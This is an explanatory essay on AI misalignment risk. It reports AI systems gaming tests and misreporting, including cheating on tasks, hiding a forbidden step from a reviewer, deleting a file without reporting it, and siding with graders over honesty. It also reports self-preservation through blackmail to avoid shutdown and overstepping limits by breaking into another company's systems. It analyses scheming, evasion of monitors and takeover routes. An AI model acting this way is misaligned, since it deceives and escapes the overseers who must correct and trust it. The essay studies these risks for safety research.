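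A system has reason to seek power when its aims extend far into the future and give little weight to permission, and when it has a real chance of succeeding. An agent that aims only to finish today's sales report gains nothing from extra time, and neither does one that gives more weight to its managers' permission than to sales. Companies could avoid much of the danger by building systems with short, bounded tasks, but they have commercial reasons to want agents that can run a project for months.

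If resistance would probably fail, an agent of this kind does better to comply and wait. Researchers call this scheming. The system behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves an ulterior aim, and it stops when it no longer needs to. The hypothesis is alarming and hard to check because good behaviour in tests doesn't rule it out.

The evidence for power-seeking is weaker than the evidence for cheating. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that, in staged scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Their newer cases include models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and coached whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower looks more like an unrequested moral judgement than a grab for power. Researchers designed the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour, so the results don't show how often it would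 occur in ordinary use. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) found that attempts to cheat on their tasks were a main cause, which suggests that the models sought access to improve their scores.

### The dispute over counting

When several aims fit the training, a counting argument is one way to predict which a system will end up with. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith, who has also put probabilities on the whole argument, applied this reasoning to scheming. A system that gets high scores honestly needs fairly specific aims, but a schemer could have almost any long-term aim, since nearly all of them would give it a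 reason to behave well during training. By this reasoning, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Consider a neural network learning to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right is

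19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Networks trained on examples of addition learn to add, even though almost all the functions that fit those examples give nonsense on other pairs of numbers. If we judged only by the number of such functions, we would expect the network to memorise its examples and fail at everything else.

Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to be perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These bad networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training avoided them, reaching 98.5% accuracy on new data in one example. Belrose and Pope conclude that the mistake is to treat every possible outcome as equally likely. That assumption holds for dice because people make them to be fair. Elsewhere, it gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities.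 For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would make every event 50% likely.

The parody defeats the simple version of the argument, but Evan Hubinger, whose 10% estimate drew attention in September, defended a corrected version in the discussion of the essay. The corrected version counts settings of the network's parameters instead of functions. In a network with ten on-off switches, a simple rule might fix three switches and leave seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 settings would produce it. A complicated rule that fixes all ten would have only one setting. Training that picked settings at random would be 128 times as likely to find the simple rule. Since addition is much simpler than a list of arbitrary answers, this count predicts that networks will learn to add.

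One commenter on the essay thought it also predicts schemers, because "have some goal, and behave well in training since that serves it" is a short description that a huge number of goals would satisfy, whereas helpfulness takes longer to specify. Another asked what the counting still added to the argument. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, yet anyone can be confident that the bias is near 0.6. Deception also takes extra computation, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story. That should make schemers less likely, though perhaps not by much if the system can already make elaborate plans.

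The remaining disagreement is about which aims are easy for a network to learn, and counting can't settle it. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming doesn't justify a figure that low, so they also argue that networks are biased against it. First, they say scheming involves chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to implement in the shallow networks that make up a deep one. This objection has weakened since 2024, because models now write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Second, they say networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. The second objection is better, though nobody has tested it on systems capable of planning an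 escape.

They also address only scheming, and the third premise is broader than that. A model can cheat, or run past the coin, without any secret plan, so the premise could be true even if no system ever schemes.

### Do models have stable aims?

A more radical objection is that talk of an AI system's goals is misleading. On this view, which Belrose and Pope call goal reductionism, a model learns many habits that different contexts trigger. People may summarise these habits as a goal for convenience, but the system contains no separate goal that could turn out to be the wrong one.

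They illustrate this with a hospital planning system. A language model proposes several plans for an operation, a second program estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the hospital uses the plan with the lowest estimate. The system has an explicit objective, to minimise the risk of a lawsuit, but it wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery even if the model proposed a billion plans. It would more likely select a plan that exploits a quirk of the second program, such as one in which the staff clean the operating room repeatedly and never operate.

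The example is a good warning against assuming that an objective somewhere inside a system will govern everything it does. But it is less comforting about harm, since the patient still doesn't get the operation. A similar point applies to Belrose and Pope's example of a frog that snaps at small black dots, which are usually flies. They think it is pointless to ask whether the frog's "real" target is flies or dots, because evolution needed only to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They may be right about frogs, but a frog moved to a room full of drifting soot will go hungry whichever answer is correct. Similarly, a system much more capable than any before it will meet situations that its developers could not put into training.

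Some recent evidence suggests that whether AI agents cheat depends heavily on context. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, using 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and if an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still copied it. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of anyone else's work. On that problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

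A fixed aim, honest or dishonest, would not produce such swings, which weakens the case that the system has pursued one secret goal since training. The swings also mean that tests of single agents can badly underestimate how often the same model will misbehave in a group. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

For the instrumental argument to hold, a system needs more than bad habits. It must also be persistent enough to carry out a plan to gain power. Developers are trying to build agents that persist with a task through many obstacles, so this requirement may become easier to meet as the products improve.

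### Siding with the grader

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on an analogy with evolution, and offer no theory that data could refute, when they claim that present training methods will produce AI with preferences very unlike human ones. The objection has some force against predictions about superintelligence, but researchers can measure whether training moves a model towards one particular unintended aim. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did so for the aim of pleasing the grader.

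They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python code, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents stated the opposite. They then compared how often the two copies wrote list comprehensions:

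grader gap = rate when the grader favours them − rate when the other party favours them.

The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and 100 points for one that always followed the grader. Using two copies matters because a single set of documents might make a model use list comprehensions more often just by mentioning them. The researchers put the claims in training documents rather than the prompt, where a capable model might treat them as false or identify the prompt as a test.

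On average across 14 coding evaluations, versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership. So the run had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

A second experiment set honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't complete its task without the tool. Højmark and colleagues' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

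| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when honesty seemed advantageous, but far less honest when it didn't. An evaluator who tested it only under the first condition would have thought that training had made it more honest in general.

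To check the method, the researchers measured an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a copy that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average gap was 33 points for the original and 86 points for the copy.

This is the best direct evidence for the third premise, because it traces a change in what guides a model's behaviour to ordinary capability training. However, the model had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat the tendency as a property of a model in a given setting, so the same model might ignore graders in everyday conversation. Their method also can't distinguish a model that follows the grader to gain approval from one that does so to protect some further aim, and only the second would be scheming. A model that merely follows its grader may be fairly safe as long as the grader is good and always present.

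They expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning and models become better at recognising when they are in training. The tendency may also become harder to measure for the same reason. In some transcripts a model recognised the experiment as a test and sided with users because it expected the graders to reward that.

### Cheating rates in December

Leading models cheat at very different rates, which suggests that cheating is not an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7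 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate of all.

The scenarios covered 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The misbehavior counted went beyond tampering with scores. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. With so few repeats, small differences between results may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be explained by chance.

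Developers' choices evidently matter, and the rate of cheating can fall within one company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. This is evidence against treating the third premise as inevitable. But even low rates add up over many runs. If runs were independent, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of them would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100.

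A cheating rate measures behaviour, and different aims could produce the same behaviour. An agent might refrain from cheating because it aims to do the job properly, or because training has taught it that graders now catch cheats. The two would score alike on the tracker but behave differently when nobody was checking. The aim behind cheating can be unclear too. MIRI cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit written rationale, which suggests that models often treat the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The counts may also be low. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its own measurements of unprompted cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

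### Automated repairs

Developers may soon be able to hand much of the work of correcting such faults to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The models to be repaired were small, and most had two to seven billion parameters.

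For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score for how much of the gap to perfect performance the method closed. The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, compared with 53% under an ordinary average. Separate checks disqualified methods that made the model significantly less capable.

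For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them. Improving on a single benchmark did not carry over in this way, which fits the lesson from the coin example that varied training rules out more of the wrong aims.

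The agents' best method also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers on each of the seven failures where the two were compared. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' entry was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

These results count against the idea that misbehaviour is too deeply embedded for training to correct. They don't establish that the repaired models had better aims, because a model that does whatever its grader rewards would also improve on benchmarks. That explanation is less likely for small models than for a frontier model, because small models are probably poor at reasoning about graders. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because the agents cheated, in some cases by hiding a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

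The procedure depended on benchmarks that could distinguish good repairs from bad ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research for which no such measure exists and people struggle to judge the results. Even if the AIs doing this research don't sabotage it, their work could contain systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Developers would then be confident that the next system was aligned when it wasn't. For example, nobody can safely test whether a system would still accept correction once it was able to refuse.

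## How misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe

A system with the wrong aims does little harm if it has little power or if somebody switches it off in time. Anyone who argues that misalignment could cause a catastrophe must therefore explain how it would lead to mass harm and why people would fail to stop it. Researchers have described several ways this could happen, and they differ so much that an objection to one may not apply to the others.

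*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) classifies the risks by how the harm develops. A "decisive" risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller disruptions. Society survives each of them but becomes less resilient, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which no single emission does much damage.

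The standard example of a decisive risk is a takeover by a superintelligence. Paul Christiano has described a slower loss of control that may still end suddenly. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors have described a loss of control that may happen without any dramatic moment. Separate disasters caused by faulty or misused AI would be sudden, but humanity could survive each one, so they threaten its whole future only if they accumulate.

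| Route | What has to be true | Speed | Could people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a superintelligence | It can defeat all opposition, and its aims conflict with human survival | Perhaps days or months once it acts | Before it gains enough power, but probably not afterwards |
| Pursuit of measurable proxies | People hand decisions to systems that pursue substitutes for what people want | Years, possibly with a sudden end | Yes, while they can still tell that something is wrong |
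| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions no longer need human workers, soldiers or taxpayers | Years or decades | Yes, but anyone who holds back alone loses out |
| Large, survivable disasters | A faulty or misused system controls something important | Hours to months | Often, and survivors can rebuild |

### Takeover by a superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) credits them with doing more than almost anyone to establish AI safety as a field. They spent decades on research, then turned to public campaigning because they believed the research would come too late.

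Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce aims that nobody intended. They argue that, whatever those aims are, a system much more intelligent than people would find a way to remove them, because people might interfere with it and because they use resources it could use. Nobody can say how it would do this, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is still predictable. Similarly, a beginner who plays chess against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win.

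This form of argument is hard to refute by finding flaws in a particular plan, since the system might choose another. But the chess comparison is incomplete, because chess players start with the same pieces. Even Stockfish can't win with only a king, and a new superintelligence would start without an army or a factory, on computers that other people own and supply with electricity. How far intelligence can make up for that is an open question. Some of the work would also be slow however intelligent the system was, because building factories and running experiments takes time.

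The usual reply is that the system could pay or deceive people into doing the physical work, and could take over machines that already exist. A paper on robotics from RAND, an American research organisation, says it is possible that millions of robots will be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. It also says that existing good practice for such machines, properly applied, could reduce the risk. A system could also behave well for years while people build the robots and connect it to everything it needs. In that case, physical limits would delay a takeover but not prevent it, though a long delay would give people more chances to notice.

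A Lawfare review of the book finds its central thesis unproven. It lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If AI progresses in small steps, many slightly weaker systems will already exist when the first superhuman one arrives, and people will be using some of them to guard networks and watch for suspicious behaviour. If progress is very fast, there may be no such defences.

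Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty is therefore harder to defend than their concern. To show that everyone would die, they have to show that every defence would fail, while someone who puts the risk at 10% only has to show that the defences might fail.

### RAND's study of extinction

A team at RAND studied whether an AI would be physically able to kill everyone. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. It then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. The collapse of society didn't count as extinction, and the team didn't consider whether an AI would try to kill everyone.

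That standard is hard to meet, because a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer's team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team examined three threats. Its conclusions below come from Vermeer's account and from passages of the full report that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

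| Threat | Main obstacle to extinction | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't reach everyone or contaminate all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Isolated communities would survive unless something sought them out | Undecided, but the team couldn't rule extinction out |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | Somebody would have to make huge amounts of very potent greenhouse gases undetected | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

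In any of these scenarios, an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people or deceive them long enough to avoid detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last is currently a serious obstacle. If most people died, the power stations and data centres would soon stop, and the AI would stop too before it could reach the survivors.

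The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and wouldn't happen by accident, but it did not uphold its original hypothesis and described the climate scenario as a potential falsification. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. That is a value judgement, which the physical analysis can't establish. He also doubts that forecasts of extinction are much use to policymakers, so he offers no probability to weigh against the benefits.

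The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It asked why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that people already know about. Its more important objection was that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's population. The group argued that an AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

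The Dutch example makes this look easier than it is. A German army was already fighting its way through the country, and the bombing worked because the attackers could obviously do it again. An AI would need an equally credible threat. On the other hand, the occupation ended after five years because armies came from abroad, and no outside army could come after a worldwide loss of control.

RAND deliberately studied only methods of extinction, so the Observatory did change the question, as one commenter complained. But a permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives. It would also remove some of the obstacles RAND identified. RAND reasoned that nobody could overheat the planet by accident because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. An AI that already governed the world would not need to hide it. It might cover the land with power stations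 and computers for some other purpose and kill people as a side effect.

Whether that would happen depends on the AI's aims. A system that cared even slightly about people might spare them, since feeding eight billion people could take very little of its resources. A completely indifferent one might not bother, just as a builder might drain a marsh without any ill will toward the frogs. We can't tell which is more likely from RAND's calculations or the surrender of the Netherlands. Estimates of the chance that AI takes control therefore don't measure the chance of human extinction.

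### Losing control to proxies

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a catastrophe in a world that already uses AI throughout the economy, in companies, police forces and governments. He argued that it probably won't involve one malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

Trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure over a short period, and these can differ from what people want. A city wants less crime, for example, but it can only count reported crimes. Suppose its AI can prevent a burglary for £1,000 or talk a victim out of reporting one for £50. Either lowers the count by one, so a system that pursues the count can lower it twenty times as much for the same money by silencing victims.

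People would notice at first, and change the measure. They might survey residents about how safe they feel, and the system might then learn to make people feel safe without making them any safer. In Christiano's account, people keep repairing the measures until the arrangement becomes too complicated for human reasoning. They then hand the repairs to AI systems, and those systems need measures of their own. Investors still "own" companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have influence.

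There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because for some time people really are getting richer. A country that slows down on AI falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this gradual failure "going out with a whimper".

A sceptic can reply that companies and officials have always gamed statistics, and that courts, journalists and elections have limited the damage. Christiano concedes that in the short run the process resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. His prediction depends on manipulation improving faster than the ability of people and institutions to expose it. That is plausible if humans have to expose it on their own, and less plausible if newspapers and courts have equally capable AI to help them.

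The second part of his story adds systems that seek influence for its own sake or as a means to something else. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce them. While institutions are strong, such systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack weakens the institutions that rewarded good behaviour. Some automated systems fail, which puts others in conditions unlike any in their training, so those fail too. The influence-seeking systems now gain more by seizing what they can than by cooperating.

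Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure", and the correlation makes it dangerous. If ten systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a crisis, the chance that all ten fail together is one in a hundred billion billion. But if all ten run on the same model and share the same flaw, that chance could be close to 1%. Using different models for different jobs would reduce the risk, though it costs more and wouldn't help much if all the models had learned the same flaws.

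The catastrophe could also happen quietly. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens, and their attempts to respond could fail in the same way. Christiano admits that any specific story like this is very unlikely to come true in detail. He also expects that if progress is fast enough, the same failures would occur inside one AI laboratory before the technology had spread.

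### Disempowerment without a hostile system

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which no AI has to seek power or deceive anyone. It starts from two reasons why large institutions serve people. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, and, at least as important, the institutions need people in order to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd.

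AI that does people's jobs better and more cheaply removes the dependence on human workers. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI gets better accounts, and the decision is reasonable on its own. But once most firms have replaced most of their workers, people can no longer exert pressure by striking. Companies can spend their larger profits on lobbying, and a state funded by taxes from those companies has more reason to listen to them than to unemployed voters. Meanwhile, AI-generated culture may change what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another in this way.

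Every system in this story could do exactly what its owner asks, so the outcome doesn't depend on training producing unintended aims, and solving alignment in the usual sense wouldn't prevent it. The failure is in how institutions relate to the people they were supposed to serve.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive 60 units of income in an economy of 100, and the economy then grows to 1,000. If their share falls to 10%, they receive 100 units and are better off, though they have lost most of their influence. If it falls to 3%, they receive 30 units and are poorer in absolute terms as well. Nothing in the process guarantees that the decline stops at 10%.

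*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how this route could lead to mass death if widespread use of AI leaves people without paid work and unable to afford what they need to survive. Since no single system is at fault, most of the remedies come late in the chain, such as meeting people's needs whether or not they have jobs. A very rich society could do that easily, but people would have to secure the guarantee while they still had power, and then rely on institutions to honour it after they had lost it.

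In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios leave out society's reaction. In his view, both contain only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society moving towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, whereas real people organise, resist and change their minds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people may decide not to go through.

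This is a good objection to any claim that the drift is inevitable, and it is consistent with the large majorities of American voters who already favour restricting superintelligence. But resistance wouldn't necessarily make the world safer. Jedlička himself expects the mere anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval, as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Governments facing unrest might come to depend on automated policing even sooner. A country that successfully resisted would also have to compete with others that hadn't.

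### Disasters that people would survive

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls an AI risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. It divides the causes into misuse by people, misaligned systems, and systemic effects that no one intended. For example, an AI-assisted cyberattack could cripple a country's financial system.

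In finance, the harm can come from ordinary competition between programs. If many trading systems sell when prices fall, their sales push prices down further and cause more selling. Exchanges can limit a crash by suspending trading, because people control the exchange and an hour's pause does little harm. A power grid is harder to pause. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that failures of advanced AI could disrupt several essential services at once, and recommends that governments write emergency plans.

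Weapons could cause the most deaths. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examine swarms of autonomous weapons, along with the barriers and disincentives to using them, and describe six ways in which AI in or around nuclear forces could make nuclear war more likely. Neither danger requires an AI with its own aims. An early-warning system that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack could lead to nuclear war if a leader has ten minutes to decide how to respond. Calling these disasters "survivable" understates the harm they could do, since RAND's finding that a nuclear war would leave survivors doesn't rule out billions of deaths.

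Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes how such disasters might add up to permanent damage. In a scenario set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed public trust, and governments watch everybody. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Unstable markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The power grids might have been repaired in a few weeks under better conditions, but people no longer have the means to organise the repairs.

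Humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any before it, citing the worldwide disruption caused by COVID-19. The pandemic reached nearly every country, which supports the idea that a collapse would spread everywhere, but those countries recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis that gives an irrecoverable collapse an extremely low probability.

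Causing extinction is harder still. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a very wide range of environments, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and overcome humanity's ability to learn and respond. Accumulated damage alone would rarely do all that, but it becomes more dangerous if something remains that prevents recovery. Christiano sees this as the main difference between his scenario and an ordinary accident, because powerful systems that seek influence would still exist after the disaster and people couldn't get rid of them.

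### Would smaller disasters prompt a correction?

Many people expect a serious accident to prompt action before an irreversible one happens. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their practices. AI companies have responded to warnings too, as OpenAI did with its two short pauses in 2026.

Penalising an AI's bad behaviour can reduce reported incidents without fixing the cause. In Karnofsky's story *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, companies first train customer-service AIs to stop giving false or offensive answers, and this works. Later, more capable systems fake research data and steal money. The companies respond as before, by penalising the behaviour and simulating more situations where it might occur. Reported incidents fall sharply, and managers take this as evidence that the next model will be safer, but the systems may have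 learned to steal only when nobody will find out.

Suppose AI agents steal 100 times a month and monitors catch 90 of the thefts. After retraining, the agents steal 20 times a month and the monitors catch two. Reported thefts have fallen by 98%, but undetected thefts have risen from 10 to 18. A manager who sees only the reports can't tell this apart from a real fix.

In the o3 experiments, the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, so the worry isn't purely hypothetical. Still, the automated repairs also worked on unfamiliar tests, which suggests that retraining isn't always superficial. Companies could check for concealment by keeping some monitors secret and out of training, but then they couldn't use everything they learn to improve the model.

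People may also get no adequate warning before a catastrophe. Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. They would then have to accept expensive precautions based only on minor incidents and theory. A system planning a takeover would have good reason not to attempt a small one first. Gradual disempowerment might happen through a long series of sensible purchases, without any incident. Faulty infrastructure would give the most warnings, but it is also the problem people could most easily recover from without them.

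A warning helps only those who are prepared to act on it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND crisis exercises about a fictional robot insurgency. Participants emphasised preparation through tougher infrastructure, a detailed response plan, and the ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly. Kasirzadeh adds that international control of the most advanced AI suits decisive risks, whereas accumulative risks call for many bodies that monitor separate sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

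AI will do much of that watching, which again raises the hope that good systems will contain bad ones. Christiano doubts that this would last, because suppressing influence-seeking systems requires a defender that understands more than they do. Once those systems outthink people, the defender has to be an AI too, and the same training pressures could corrupt it. But a defender's task can be much narrower than its opponent's. A simple program that detects unauthorised access and cuts the power doesn't need to be capable of running a company. The program helps only while people can safely let it cut the power, which may no longer be possible once hospitals and food deliveries depend on the same machines.

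## How fast the danger could arrive

People have more chances to correct a dangerous system if AI improves slowly. If AI takes twenty years to get from helping programmers to outthinking everyone, early accidents can lead to inquiries and new laws before then. If it takes one year, a superintelligence may arrive while a parliament is still debating its response to an early accident.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expect AI to automate AI research and then reach superintelligence within a few years. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations change slowly even when technology improves quickly.

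### The feedback loop

AI researchers think of ideas, write code, run experiments on large numbers of chips and interpret the results. AI already does some of this work. If a new model makes the researchers faster, they finish its successor sooner, and the successor makes them faster again. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it doesn't require any system to rewrite its own code. People can remain part of the loop, doing less of the work as the models get better.

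The loop doesn't have to speed up, because researchers make the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work. In a simple version,

months for the next generation = months for the last one × (growth in difficulty ÷ growth in research speed).

Suppose the first generation takes a year and every generation doubles the speed of research. The outcome then depends on how much harder each generation is than the one before:

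| Work needed, compared with the previous generation | Second generation | Fifth generation | Tenth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 3.8 months | 0.9 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 times as much | 15 months | 29 months | 89 months |

If AI doubles the speed of research with every generation, and each generation requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, ten generations take less than four years. The last five take under nine months. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. But if each generation requires 2.5 times as much work as the last, each takes longer despite the faster research. So progress accelerates only if research speed grows faster than the work required.

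Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop can weaken at any stage, but most likely at the second, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. If half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast workers would only double its speed. More chips would let a company run more experiments at once, but the factories that make them take years to build.

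### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the fast version as a detailed story. Early in 2027, a fictional American company automates coding. Its AI then takes over the research too, and by the end of the year the company has a superintelligence. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and replaces the system with one it can understand better, and people survive.

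The title *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and each later year a little less, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably come after it.

They have since revised their dates several times, using different milestones. One is an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Another is a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

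| When | Forecast or finding |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year in the original scenario |
| February 2026 | Measured progress is at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75% |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 |
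| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |

The February figure comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which calculated that at 65% of the original pace, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But by April, AI agents had improved at coding faster than Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) expected, according to their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

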